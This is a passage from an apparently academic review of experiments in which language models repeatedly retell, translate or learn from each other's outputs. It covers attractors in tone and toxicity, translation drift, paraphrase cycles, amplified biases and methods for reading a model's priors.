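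In another study, a text contained four arguments about housing or about a controversial campus speaker. Two were strong, meaning that people find such considerations relevant and think of them unprompted, and two were weaker. The strong arguments kept 25% of their key terms and the weak ones 14%, while arguments for and against the proposal did about equally well. When each argument was retold on its own, most of the difference between strong and weak disappeared. This suggests that content can gain an advantage merely from competing with other content in the same text, which is a reason for caution about Nancy's story.

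The last study followed social media posts about leaving a job and moving to Seattle. Each post expressed a different emotion, and another language model judged which emotion was dominant. After 100 steps, Gemini received one more instruction, to share the information with a human reader.

| Original emotion | Still dominant after 100 steps | Still dominant after the step for a human reader |
|---|---|---|
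| Anxiety | 96% | 27% |
| Anger | 94% | 59% |
| Joy | 89% | 92% |
| Hope | 32% | 24% |
| Disgust | 4% | 1% |

Of the posts that originally expressed disgust, the judge labelled 61% hopeful. It had to choose one of the five emotions and could not answer "neutral", so some of these posts may only have become bland. The posts that started with disgust ended up almost exactly in the middle of a separate scale from very negative to very positive. Even the posts that stayed angry or anxious became somewhat less negative, in line with earlier experiments where chains moved towards harmless and positive text.

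These results don't directly contradict ChatGPT's bias toward bad news, because Acerbi and Stubbersfield counted events, whereas Ghafouri and Ferrara measured tone. A model can keep the broken seatbelt while describing it calmly. The table also shows that what survives depends on more than the number of retellings. Anxiety had survived 100 retellings almost intact, but a single change of audience removed most of it.

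### Why readers trusted the result

Ghafouri and Ferrara then recruited about 200 people for each study. Some read the original text, and others read the version that had gone through 100 steps and the final rewrite for a human reader. For the library story, people who read the original answered 81% of the factual questions correctly, compared with 42% for those who read the final version.

According to the work's summary, people nevertheless found the transmitted texts more credible and polished. Only the study on sweeteners measured credibility. On a scale from 1 to 7, the hedged text's rating rose from 3.8 to 4.4 and the assertive one's from 3.4 to 4.3. Readers also found the new versions' level of confidence more appropriate. In the other studies, readers found the transmitted library story less informative, the texts on data privacy and the campus speaker less fair to different views,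 and the emotional posts less genuine.

The most likely explanation for the higher credibility is that the researchers had deliberately written the originals to sound too cautious or too sure, and the chain gave both the moderate confidence that readers expect of an informative text. A single edit might have had the same effect. The experiment can't rule this out, because no group read a version that Gemini had rewritten only once. It does show that readers can trust a text more even though its confidence no longer reflects how sure the original author was. If the hedges in the original were justified, readers of the final version lose that information and have no way to notice that it is missing.

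### A single summary is not a chain

Even a single summary can depart far from its source. Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues (2026), in *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent*, report tests from 2021 on an early version of GPT-3, before OpenAI had done much to control its behaviour. They asked it to summarise laws, speeches and philosophical works from several countries. One passage of Australian law described owning a gun as a privilege that depends on public safety. GPT-3 turned it into a warning that the government would eventually confiscate all firearms, with a call for citizens to contact their representatives. It also turned a feminist text by Simone de Beauvoir into dating advice. The values in United Nations documents survived better, perhaps because their authors had already negotiated wording that many countries could accept.

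The researchers ran each English text six times and chose examples to show what could happen, not how often it did. GPT-3 at that time had little training in following instructions, and over 93% of its training text was in English, much of it American. It may therefore have continued the passage as an American website would, instead of summarising it. The tests are weak evidence about current models.

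Johnson and colleagues call these changes "value drift", by which they mean only differences between a text and its summary. Others use the term for a lasting change over successive models. Each of the six runs started from the original law, so no error could build on an earlier one. More runs would have measured the first step more precisely, but they would not have shown what happens at the second. If GPT-3 had been given its own warning about confiscation to summarise next, it might have repeated the warning, made it more alarming or dropped it. In Kashima's human chains, early retellers sometimes favoured details that later disappeared, while in Gemini's texts about data privacy, the language of frameworks kept accumulating over all 100 steps.

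## Where long retelling chains settle

Three summaries are too few to show where a chain ends up. Perez and colleagues ran chains of 50 generations with six models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, Meta's Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B, and Mistral AI's Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B. In each chain, the model repeated one of three tasks, which were to rephrase a text without changing its meaning, to write a new text inspired by it, or to continue it. They ran each model on each task five times for each of 20 starting texts, for a total of 1,800 chains.

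The starting texts were ten news articles, five scientific abstracts and five social media comments. The researchers chose them to cover the range of each property they wanted to measure, so the comments range from harmless to very toxic and the abstracts from easy to hard. They needed this variety to test whether chains with different starting points approach the same attractor.

Software scored every text for toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length. Toxicity runs from 0 to 1 and comes from a classifier trained on comments that people had labelled. Positivity runs from −1 to 1 and depends mainly on a list of words with emotional ratings. Difficulty reflects sentence length and the share of long words, and length is a count of characters. None of the four scores depends on whether a text is still accurate or still about the same subject.

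### A formula for the end point

For each model, task and property, Perez and colleagues plotted 100 dots, one per chain. A dot's horizontal position is the score of the starting text, and its vertical position is the score after 50 generations. They then fitted a straight line through the dots:

final = *I* + *s* × initial

Here *I* is the intercept and *s* is the slope. If *s* is 1 and *I* is 0, a text's final score equals its initial score. If *s* is 0, the initial score does not help predict the final one.

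A fixed point is a score *x* that the formula leaves unchanged, so *x* = *I* + *s* × *x*. Solving for *x* gives *I* / (1 − *s*), which the researchers call the attractor's position. Subtracting *x* from both sides of the fitted equation gives

final − *x* = *s* × (initial − *x*)

Each application of the formula therefore multiplies a score's distance from the fixed point by *s*. The researchers call 1 − *s*, the share of the distance removed, the attractor's strength. If *s* lies between −1 and 1, repeated applications bring any score closer to the fixed point.

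Suppose that for positivity *I* is 0.3 and *s* is 0.4. The fixed point is 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5, and the strength is 0.6. A gloomy text that starts at −0.5 moves as follows.

| Generations | 0 | 50 | 100 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positivity | −0.5 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.436 |
| Distance from 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.064 |

The columns are 50 generations apart because the line relates the start of a whole chain to its end. Perez and colleagues stopped at 50 generations, so the last two columns are extrapolations, based on the assumption that a machine-written text with a score of 0.10 would behave like a human-written one with the same score. A chain that changed only in its first few steps would give the same *I* and *s*, but it would stay at 0.10 rather than approach 0.5. When *s* is close to 0, the assumption makes little difference because the fixed point is almost the same as the average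 final score.

### What strengthens the pull

Every combination of model, task and property had a slope between −1 and 1, and so had an attractor by this definition. The strength depended clearly on how much freedom the task gave the model. Continuing a text gave a strength 0.22 to 0.42 higher than rephrasing it, and taking inspiration gave one 0.04 to 0.24 higher. (These are 95% credible intervals, ranges that contain the true difference with 95% probability if the statistical model is right.)

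Continuing and rephrasing a text differ in more than how much freedom they give the model, since a continuation need not repeat anything from the original. To isolate the effect of freedom, the researchers asked Llama3-8B to write a text inspired by the last one while making "very minor", "a few small", "moderate", "notable" or "radical" changes. The more change the instruction allowed, the stronger the attractors for toxicity, positivity and difficulty became. Length was the exception, probably because a request for radical changes is about a text's content rather than its length.

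Toxicity had the strongest attractors of the four properties, by at least 0.12. Llama3-70B and GPT-4o-mini had weaker attractors than GPT-3.5, Llama3-8B and Mixtral-8x7B. Llama3-8B's chains settled at a less positive tone than those of most other models. GPT-3.5 and Llama3-8B tended to shorten texts, while GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral-8x7B tended to lengthen them.

The statistical analysis nevertheless found no reliable difference between models in the length at which texts settle. Its credible intervals for length are about 5.5 characters wide, almost exactly the width that standard normal priors would produce without any data. The analysis probably could not have detected a difference of hundreds of characters, so its null result is little evidence that the models settle at the same length.

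Perez and colleagues also compared two models before and after instruction tuning, which is further training to follow requests. The tuned versions settled on shorter and more difficult texts. Tuning strengthened the attractor for toxicity and weakened the one for difficulty, but barely changed where toxicity and positivity settled. The researchers suggest developers had already filtered the original training data to suit people's preferences. If so, the polite tone at the end of these chains does not come from instruction tuning alone.

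The freedom each task gives the model may also explain why a higher temperature strengthened Llama3-8B's attractors for rephrasing and inspiration but not for continuation. The added randomness would loosen the stricter tasks but have little effect on continuation, which is already loose.

When Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B took turns in the same chain, the attractor was often, but not always, between the attractors of the two models on their own. Averaging the models' separate results is therefore an unreliable way to predict where a mixed chain will settle, as Navarro and colleagues found for learners with unequal priors.

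These are also the two models whose toxicity ranking reversed within nine generations, but that comparison comes from a single starting text. Across all the texts and tasks, both models settled so close to zero that the analysis found no reliable difference between them. The example shows that a one-step test can pick the wrong model for a particular chain, but it doesn't show that Llama3-8B is generally less toxic.

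### What a high strength can mean

Strength measures how little the final score depends on the initial one, not how closely the chains converge. Suppose a model ignored its input and wrote texts with positivity scores scattered randomly between −1 and 1. The fitted line would be flat, with both *s* and *I* near 0. The formula would then give an attractor at 0 with close to maximum strength, even though few texts would score near 0.

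Noise in the scoring has a milder effect of the same kind. Imagine a chain that perfectly preserves the tone of every text, while the scores also depend on accidents of wording that change with each rephrasing. If those accidents account for a fifth of the variance in the initial scores, the slope falls from 1 to 0.8. The formula then reports a strength of 0.2 where nothing has moved. (A random walk, in which each step adds a random change to the last score, would leave the slope near 1 unless it ran into the ends of the scale.)

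The spread of the final scores helps to tell convergence from forgetting. For toxicity, the final scores form a narrow peak near zero, which clearly points to convergence. But positivity scores formed two peaks in both Llama models. A straight line cannot represent this pattern because it has only one fixed point. If texts moved from −0.5 to −0.9 and from 0.5 to 0.9, the slope would be 1.8, and the formula would give no attractor even though there are two.

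Ghafouri and Ferrara's experiments include one case where the formula would work well and one where it would fail. In their chains about artificial sweeteners, the texts approached an assertiveness of about 4.4 out of 10 from both sides. The average gap between the five more cautious versions and the five more confident ones shrank from 3.06 points to 0.25, equivalent to a slope of about 0.08 and a strength of 0.92. Individual chains also ended close together, with a standard deviation of a little over half a point. The texts did converge, although those that started more confident still ended very slightly more confident.

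In the other case, the researchers wrote five versions of a post about changing jobs, ranging in emotional intensity from flat to overwhelmed. A language model rated each version's intensity from 1 to 7.

| Version | Start | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | 2.30 | 1.06 |
| Low | 3.16 | 1.83 |
| Medium | 4.02 | 3.17 |
| High | 5.05 | 1.50 |
| Very high | 6.75 | 3.65 |

All five posts became calmer, but not in proportion to where they started. The "high" post, with its exclamation marks, ended up calmer than the moderately excited one. A straight line through the five averages has a slope of 0.46 and a fixed point of about 0.5. The scale begins at 1, so the line can't correctly predict where the chains settle.

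Perez and colleagues checked their method by fitting the line to the first 10 generations and comparing its predictions with the texts after 50. Judged by eye, the scores had moved in the predicted directions, although one predicted attractor lay outside the plotted range. A stricter test would have compared the predictions with a simpler forecast, such as no change after generation 10.

Their experiment also had no control in which something other than a language model made random changes. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) included one in *Mutation Without Variation*, but they studied computer programs instead of prose. They had language models repeatedly alter short programs that steer an agent around a grid, and accepted every valid change for 300 steps. In 87% of the chains, more than 93% of the changes led back to a program structure the chain had already visited. Most of the remaining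 variety came from details such as turning left instead of right. In the control, a conventional algorithm replaced random parts of the same programs with random code, and the chains did not converge to a comparable degree.

That is good evidence that the models' preferences caused the convergence, rather than repeated change itself. It does not show how much of the strength of convergence in Perez's chains is due to noise, because programs in a tiny artificial language offer far fewer possibilities than prose.

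### Chains that cycle or break down

A chain can settle into a cycle rather than a single text. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models paraphrase sentences 15 times in a row and found that the texts tended to alternate between two forms. In one chain, the US Senate filibuster was a "safeguard" in one version, a "protection" in the next, and then a "safeguard" again.

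To measure this, the researchers compared each text with the one two steps earlier. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity for English sentences was 0.60 for Llama3-70B and 0.86 for Alibaba's small Qwen2.5-7B. The much larger Qwen2.5-72B also showed a particularly strong cycle. A text that never changed would also score 1, so a high score alone does not prove a cycle. But the full comparisons show that texts from even steps resemble each other, as do texts from odd steps, which is direct evidence of alternation.

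According to Wang and colleagues, the pattern arises because paraphrasing is reversible. If one sentence is a good paraphrase of another, the second is also a good paraphrase of the first, so a model can easily return to the first. They found similar cycles when models repeatedly polished a text or translated it back and forth. Switching at random between four prompts, or alternating between four models, did not break the cycles.

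The design favours repetition, however, because at each step the researchers generated ten candidates and passed on the most probable one, which removes much of the usual randomness. Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, tested how much this matters. When a model always chose the most probable next word, its chains soon reached a fixed sentence or a short cycle. Qwen2.5-7B kept switching between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". Any process without randomness must eventually repeat itself if the number of possible texts is finite, so the interesting result is the speed.

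With ordinary sampling, the same models produced many more distinct sentences over 50 steps, and whole paragraphs rarely repeated word for word. Longer starting sentences generally led to more variants. Geng and colleagues conclude that repeated processing can increase or reduce diversity, depending on the settings and the starting sentence.

This is consistent with the attractors for tone and difficulty. The two sentences about a prologue would get nearly the same scores on all four of Perez's measures, so a chain can switch between them, or keep producing new wordings, with almost no change in its scores. Likewise, the theory of learners who sample predicts that the mix of outcomes across many chains becomes stable while each chain keeps changing.

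Some chains that seem settled later break down. In one of Perez's examples, Mistral-7B continued a post about making Chinese chess accessible to disabled players. The text contained 12 hashtags at generation 13 and 283 at generation 14. By generation 45, little remained except hashtags and short slogans about inclusive design. In several runs from the same starting text, the text's length jumped and later fell back to its earlier level. The researchers removed the hashtags before their main analysis, so the attractors they report for Mistral-7B's continuations leave out this behaviour.

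### Bad news and a positive tone

These results seem to conflict with those of Acerbi and Stubbersfield, whose ChatGPT summaries kept more bad news than good. Perez's chains ended roughly 0.1 to 0.5 points more positive, on the scale from −1 to 1, when models took inspiration from a text or continued it than when they rephrased it. The angry messages also became polite.

Much of the difference probably comes from the task. A summariser has to decide what to leave out, and a preference for bad news can affect those decisions. A model that continues a text can write whatever comes next, so its preferences about new content matter more. Rephrasing is the closest of Perez's tasks to summarising, because both are supposed to preserve what the source says. The distribution of positivity changed little in the rephrasing task, and the drift toward positive text appeared mainly when the models could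 add their own material.

The measures differ too. Perez's software rated words instead of counting events, so a text could keep the bad news and still score as positive. Low toxicity is even weaker evidence of a preference for good news, since a sober report of a plane crash is negative but not toxic.

The choice of model seems less important, though not irrelevant. GPT-3.5, one of the models in Perez's experiment, belongs to the same family as the early ChatGPT that favoured bad news. Still, the two versions were about a year apart, and Llama3-8B's less positive end point shows that models can differ even on the same task. A direct test would have one model summarise, rephrase and continue the same balanced story, and would count the surviving events and score the tone. For now, the two findings are compatible, because a model may preferentially keep bad events when it has to cut a text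 and write pleasantly when it has room to add.

### When the task is to preserve the meaning

Translation leaves a model less freedom than continuing a story, but errors can still build up. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), Mohamed, Geng and colleagues had models translate English texts into another language and back 100 times. They used 150 passages each from book summaries, film scripts and BBC news, and prompted the models to preserve all the original meaning.

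In one news story, a lorry driver was fined after his load of slabs fell off and wrecked a passing car. Llama-3.1-8B repeatedly translated the story into Thai and back. By the tenth round, a bus had been fined instead. By the fiftieth, the bus was being compensated after a rock hit it and caused an explosion, and by the hundredth, the bus had become a small car. Each version is a plausible news story, so a reader who saw only the last one would have no reason to suspect that the original involved a lorry.

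The researchers measured such errors by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet split each translation into single statements and check whether the original supported them. On the news articles, accuracy fell roughly four to five times as fast through Thai as through French for both Llama and Mistral-7B. Results were better through French, German and Dutch than through Vietnamese, Chinese and Thai. Mohamed and colleagues suggest this is because the models had seen less of some languages in training. Similarity to English may also explain the difference, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

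Mixing models did not have a consistent effect. When chains used both Llama and Mistral-7B, the French chains became slightly less accurate than with either model alone. The Thai chains were more accurate than with Mistral-7B alone but less accurate than with Llama alone. In longer loops that passed through both French and Thai, adding a third model, Google's Gemma, slowed the loss of accuracy a little.

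Adding Chinese and German to the loop sped up the loss, but it also raised the number of translations per round from three to five, so the extra steps may explain the difference. In all these longer loops, the original supported only 5 to 8% of the statements by the tenth round and about 4% by the hundredth, so almost all of the loss happened in the first ten rounds.

Whether a chain has settled depends on what the researcher measures. When the same team had models rephrase news articles, the wording quickly moved away from the original, while factual accuracy was still falling after 100 rounds. Perez's scores for tone could have stabilized long before round 100.

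When Llama translated text through French with the temperature close to zero, accuracy fell a little in the first two rounds and then held steady, whereas at a temperature of 1 it kept falling. This fits Perez's finding that a higher temperature strengthens attractors in rephrasing, if strength partly measures how fast a chain loses information from its starting text.

Stricter instructions also helped. Llama preserved more when the prompt told it not to add, omit or change any detail than when the prompt only asked for a translation. *The PIMMUR Principles* also tested the effect of instructions, by replicating an earlier telephone game by Liu and colleagues in which each copy of GPT-3.5 had to pass the message on "as accurately as possible". The replication ran 100 chains with that phrase, 100 without it, and 100 in which the model was told to be as inaccurate as possible.

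Messages moved away from the original meaning significantly faster without the request for accuracy. The replication found no significant difference between making no such request and asking for inaccuracy. However, the *p*-value was 0.079, and failing to detect a difference is not evidence that the two conditions are the same.

*The PIMMUR Principles* concludes that the high fidelity in the original experiment was an artefact of the prompt. This is a fair objection to treating the chain as a model of human rumour, since people who gossip are seldom told to be accurate. The paper also faults such simulations, including Perez's, for using copies without memory that merely paraphrase what they receive. Neither criticism is a reason not to use the chains to study language models themselves. Many real systems pass text between copies without memory, and their developers choose the instructions,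 so the effect of four words in a prompt matters to them in practice.

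## Chains in which models learn from examples in the prompt

When a chain passes on examples in a prompt, each copy of the model must infer what the examples have in common before it can write new ones. This gives the model's prior more influence than it has in a retelling, where the model can copy most of the text. In some experiments, the model is also asked to state the rule it has inferred.

Ren and colleagues use this procedure to show that chains exaggerate a model's biases. But *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) uses it to measure a model's prior, which works only if chains reproduce the prior without exaggerating it. Whether a chain exaggerates the prior depends largely on whether the model always picks the most probable rule or samples among the rules.

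### A rule about a light

Ren and colleagues adapted a test called Abstract Causal Reasoning (ACRE), which involves a light and several objects. Each object is "on" (it turns on the light), "off" (it does not) or "undetermined". An example lists some of the objects and the state of the light. Suppose B alone leaves the light off, B and C together give "undetermined", and A, B and C together turn it on. The model should infer that A is on, B is off and C is undetermined. It then writes new examples, such as A and C together turning on the light, and the next copy of the model infers a rule from those.

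A rule marks each of five objects as "on", "off" or "undetermined", so there are 3<sup>5</sup> = 243 possible rules, few enough to calculate the probability of each. The models stated their rules in a fixed format, so the researchers could read off the probability of each object's label and multiply these to get the probability of a rule. They measured the spread of probability across the rules as entropy, which is zero when a single rule has all the probability. Entropy fell almost to zero over the chain, and fell faster at lower temperatures.

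This shows that the copies became certain, but not that they became biased, because once one copy commits to a rule and writes clear examples of it, the next will be confident too, whatever the rule is. To see whether chains move towards the prior, the researchers had to know what the prior favoured, so they planted a bias.

The researchers renamed the fifth object "screen" and added a sentence to the instructions: "Turn off the screen after the experiment." The sentence has nothing to do with whether the screen triggers the light, but it made the models more likely to call the screen "off". The effect was weaker when the instruction was "Close the screen", which avoids the word "off", or when the examples called the object a "Sony screen". It was stronger when the sentence came before the examples. The researchers used such variations to build six levels of bias.

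The rule behind the first examples left the screen undetermined. When only one object in that rule turned on the light, the probability that the model called the screen "off" still rose close to 1 at five of the six levels. When four objects turned on the light, the bias grew less easily. Ren and colleagues describe this as strong evidence competing with the prior, as Bayes' rule predicts.

The evidence was probably not stronger. If the other four objects all turn on the light, only the example where the screen appears alone is informative about it. If one of the four turns on the light and the other three are off, 8 of the 31 possible combinations show that the screen is not off. A careful reasoner would therefore find more evidence against the bias in the supposedly weak case. The models did the opposite, perhaps because the word "on" appeared in more of the examples and offset the "off"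 in the instructions. So examples can hold back a bias, but this experiment does not show that the models weighed them as Bayes' rule requires. Every copy also read the planted sentence, so the bias did not have to be passed on through the examples alone.

### A checker that cannot see the bias

The researchers then added a selection step. They chose eight starting examples that fit two rules, which were identical except that one had the screen off. They treated the screen-off rule as correct, so the planted bias was now helpful. In some chains, the model checked whether its rule explained the eight original examples and revised it if not. In others, a separate program checked the rule and reported the result to the model. The table shows results for the rules at the end of the chains, averaged over ten target rules.

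| Model | Check | Original examples explained (of 8) | Screen off | Screen off and all 8 explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (older) | None | 4.8 | 70% | 15% |
| | Self-check | 7.0 | 40% | 20% |
| | External | 7.7 | 80% | 45% |
| GPT-3.5 (newer) | None | 5.6 | 80% | 0% |
| | Self-check | 6.6 | 95% | 35% |
| | External | 7.4 | 100% | 55% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | None | 6.4 | 90% | 30% |
| | Self-check | 7.0 | 60% | 15% |
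| | External | 7.5 | 90% | 50% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | None | 5.5 | 20% | 10% |
| | External | 6.5 | 30% | 30% |

With only ten target rules, a difference like 70% versus 80% means little, but the external checker gave the most accurate rules for every model. It also left the screen "off" at least as often as the alternatives did. Self-checking improved accuracy less, and in two of three models it made the desired answer about the screen less common. Mixtral has no self-check result because it broke the instructions too often.

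Both rules explain all eight examples, so the external checker could not favor either one's treatment of the screen. It corrected mistakes about the other objects but left the planted bias about the screen in place. If that bias had been harmful, the checker would have made the rules more accurate while most of them still shared the same flaw. Testing outputs for accuracy does not limit a bias on questions that the test cannot settle.

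Some of the gain in accuracy probably comes from access to the original examples rather than from selection. Both kinds of check compare the rule with those examples, which later copies in the unchecked chains don't receive. A comparison with an unchecked chain in which every copy also received the eight original examples would show how much the checking itself contributes.

### Acronyms that turn into ordinary words

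Ren and colleagues' second task was closer to most uses of language models, where nobody asks the model to state its rule. The model read 20 acronyms with the words they stand for, such as IL for "infinite loop", and wrote 20 more, which the next copy learned from. The researchers called an acronym easy if it was also one of the 60,000 most frequent English words, and hard otherwise. They expected easy acronyms to dominate because language models tend to favour common words.

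They also kept all the acronyms in a growing pool. In some chains, each copy learned from a random sample of the pool, and in others only from the hard acronyms in the pool.

| Easy acronyms at the start | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the end, learning from the last batch | 44% | 94% | 93% | 98% | 96% |
| At the end, random sample of the pool | 91% | 60% | 96% | 89% | 83% |
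| At the end, hard acronyms only | 22% | 25% | 45% | 34% | 50% |

Without a filter, common words took over in four of the five cases, even when they had made up only a fifth of the starting examples. Ren and colleagues write that the filter for hard acronyms pushed the share of easy acronyms below its starting level, but in these figures that happened only in the chains that started at 40%. The filter greatly limited the bias, though the models kept producing easy acronyms even when every example they saw was hard. With this filter, the share of easy acronyms rose at first, then fell as hard acronyms accumulated in the pool.

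A filter can also steer two properties at once. When the researchers favoured long, easy acronyms, the final averages ranged from 5.2 to 7.7 letters, compared with about 4 when they favoured short ones. They warn that selecting for one property can let others shift unnoticed. Their example is the average frequency of the words, which changed although they say no filter targeted it. However, they had defined "easy" by frequency, so this is hardly a separate property. The model's weights stayed fixed in all these chains, and *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* presents its fine-tuning experiments as the complement to them.

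### Made-up words for colours

Chains of this kind can also create order from noise. In *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, Imel and Zaslavsky (2025) taught models to name colours with invented words such as "tovo" and "feglu". The prompt gave each colour as three numbers, with no mention of colour. The first copy of the model learned from examples with random labels. Each copy then labelled a standard grid of 330 colours, and a sample of its labels became the next copy's examples.

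Within about four generations, the vocabularies came close to a theoretical optimum, where a language makes only the distinctions it needs for a given level of accuracy. They also came to resemble the colour vocabularies of human languages. This happened without a selection step, whereas the artificial languages of Kirby's volunteers shrank to between two and five words when they were not filtered.

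Only Google's Gemini 2.0 developed vocabularies as varied in complexity as those of human languages. Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5 settled on simpler ones. When the chain started with 14 words and 84 examples, most of the models lost many distinctions at once. Imel and Zaslavsky suggest that they were worse at learning from so many examples. If so, a chain's vocabulary can become simple because the models fail to learn everything in the examples, rather than because of a bias towards simplicity. After the rapid change of the first four generations, many chains kept slowly losing distinctions, even once they had reached the optimum.

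### Reading a prior from a chain

Researchers began using chains to read a language model's prior before chatbots were common. BERT, which Google released in 2018, fills in missing words using the context on both sides. In *Probing BERT's priors with serial reproduction chains*, Yamakoshi, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022) repeatedly hid a random word in a sentence and had BERT replace it. "Food was running short" became "time was running short" and then "time was running out". They discarded the first 1,000 rounds of each chain and then kept only every 500th sentence, so that the samples would not depend on the starting sentence or on each other.

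Because BERT's training text is known, the chains' output can be compared with it. The frequency ranking of words in the chains correlated at 0.75 with the ranking in the training text, compared with 0.48 for a rival sampling method. BERT produced slightly too many nouns and too few verbs, and it produced some strange sentences, such as one about a girl who grew up with "three sisters and ten sisters".

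Zhu and Griffiths had no access to GPT-4's training text. They ran 100 chains per task at a temperature of 1, and the chains were much shorter, with 12 steps each. In one task, the prompt gives a man's current age and asks how old he will live to be. If GPT-4 answers 80, a program picks a random age between 1 and 80 for the next prompt. Because the program generates the data, GPT-4's prior can affect the chain only through its answers. If those answers are samples from a posterior, the convergence proof implies that they will eventually follow GPT-4's prior for lifespans.

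The researchers chose tasks that psychologists had already used in chains of people. Six of the tasks were about everyday quantities, including film takings, the length of poems and baking times for cakes. GPT-4's most common answers matched those from people, though the shape of the distributions sometimes differed. People overestimated how long the pharaohs reigned, because they had modern lifespans in mind, and GPT-4's answers were more realistic. The researchers made all these comparisons by eye, because the human results were available only as published graphs.

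In another task, GPT-4 judged how strongly a protein switches a gene on or off. Zhu and Griffiths could test the prior recovered from this task by using it to predict GPT-4's answers to new questions. For proteins that switch the gene on, the predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual answers, but a prior that treats all strengths as equally likely did almost as well, at 0.85. For proteins that switch it off, the correlation was 0.79 with the recovered prior and 0.72 with the equal one, but the recovered prior had a slightly larger typical error. The recovered prior was therefore only a little more useful than assuming that GPT-4 had no expectations.

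Zhu and Griffiths also wanted forecasts that GPT-4 tended to avoid giving when asked directly. They gave it a completion year for a first stage, such as human-level AI, and asked for the year of the next stage, such as superhuman AI. A program then picked a new year for the first stage at random between 2024 and GPT-4's answer. The median answers were 2042 for superhuman AI, 2045 for zero carbon emissions and 2050 for a colony on Mars.

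Such a date need not reflect any belief about when the event will happen. Suppose GPT-4 simply added nine years to whatever year it received. The program picks, on average, a year halfway between 2024 and the last answer, so the answers would settle at an average of 2042. At that point the program would pick 2033 on average, and adding nine years would give 2042 again.

### How a chain can settle on a false prior

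The result for coin flips raises a similar problem. GPT-4 receives the outcomes of ten flips and predicts how many heads will come up in the next 100. If it predicts 70, a program simulates ten flips of a coin with a 70% chance of heads and gives the results to the next copy of GPT-4. By the twelfth step, most predictions were close to 0 or 100, a pattern that Zhu and Griffiths also found in human data. Taken literally, this pattern means that GPT-4 expects most coins to land on the same side almost every time.

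Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, give a simpler explanation. A model with no expectations would always answer with the percentage of heads it sees, so seven heads in ten flips would give 70. The next ten flips, generated with a 70% chance of heads, might include eight heads, making the next answer 80. Nothing pulls the answers back towards the middle. If all ten flips ever come up heads, the answer is 100 and every later flip is also heads. Likewise, if all ten come up tails, the answer stays at 0.

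Every such chain eventually reaches all heads or all tails, although none of the copies was biased toward such unfair coins. The cause is random copying, which can also bring a stereotype into every story. Because the copying is random, the share of chains that end in all heads equals the share of heads at the start. More than half of the chains reach one of the two extremes within twelve steps.

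Cui and Yu therefore propose running the same chain from different starting values. If a model samples from a posterior, the influence of the starting value should fade, so a chain whose final distribution still depends on it is not measuring a prior. They tested this at temperature 1, with starting values from zero to ten heads.

| Model | Where the chains ended | Did the start matter? |
|---|---|---|
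| GPT-4o-mini | All heads or all tails | Yes |
| GPT-4o | Almost always all heads | No |
| Gemma-2-2B | Mostly all tails | No |
| Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Spread around half heads | No |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Mostly few heads | No |

GPT-4o-mini behaved almost exactly like the imaginary model with no expectations. GPT-4o avoided predicting zero heads, so a chain could leave all tails but stayed at all heads once it got there. Cui and Yu do not conclude from this that GPT-4o believes coins always land heads.

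GPT-4o's result also shows that the test can rule out sampling from a posterior but cannot confirm it. If the result depends on where the chain starts, the model is not sampling from a posterior, but a model that passes may still be answering almost deterministically. Learners who always pick the most probable hypothesis can also pass. In the two-symbol example, they settled at 90% from any start, even though their prior was 60%.

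This weakens Cui and Yu's reading of the lifespan task. All their models' chains reached similar distributions from every starting age, which they take as a sign of sampling. But a model that always answered 80 for men under 75, and the man's age plus a few years for older men, would also produce this result. The prior inferred from its chain would then be much narrower than its real uncertainty about lifespans.

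Zhu and Griffiths' interpretation of the coin results is weakened the most. Cui and Yu did not test the original GPT-4, but its answers about coins are what a model with no expectations would produce, so they are not good evidence of a prior that GPT-4 shares with people. The most common answers about everyday quantities are more reliable evidence, because even a deterministic model has to draw on its estimate of what is typical. The spread of these answers is less reliable.

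The objection partly supports Ren and colleagues, since models that tend to pick the most probable answer are more likely to exaggerate their biases, but this does not mean that all models do so on all tasks. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) measured the probabilities that small open models gave to heads and tails on the next flip. All the models initially leaned towards heads. As they saw more flips, their probabilities changed roughly as Bayes' rule requires, though with extra weight on recent flips. A model that draws its next flip from such probabilities is sampling, but the same model might give one fixed number when asked how many heads to expect in 100 flips. Whether a chain exaggerates a bias may therefore depend on the form of the question.

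### Priors without the risk of drift

Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026), in *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls*, ran chains with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL. At each step, the model received two generated images and chose the one that better matched a trait, such as the more trustworthy-looking face. The next pair contained the chosen image and a slightly altered version of it. They ran ten chains of 2,000 choices for each trait and model. The method assumes that a model with a slight preference chooses the preferred image only slightly more often. If it always chose that image, the chain would move towards a favourite face and understate the variety of faces that the model associates with trustworthiness.

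Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, avoid this problem by not using a chain. They ask a model many questions that contain no evidence for any answer, and essentially average the relative probabilities it gives to the possible answers. They do not assume that the model follows Bayes' rule. In one test, small Gemma and Llama models had to guess how many places each letter of a coded message had been shifted, but the text was actually random letters. One Gemma model strongly favoured a single shift, possibly because the classic Caesar cipher uses a shift of three.

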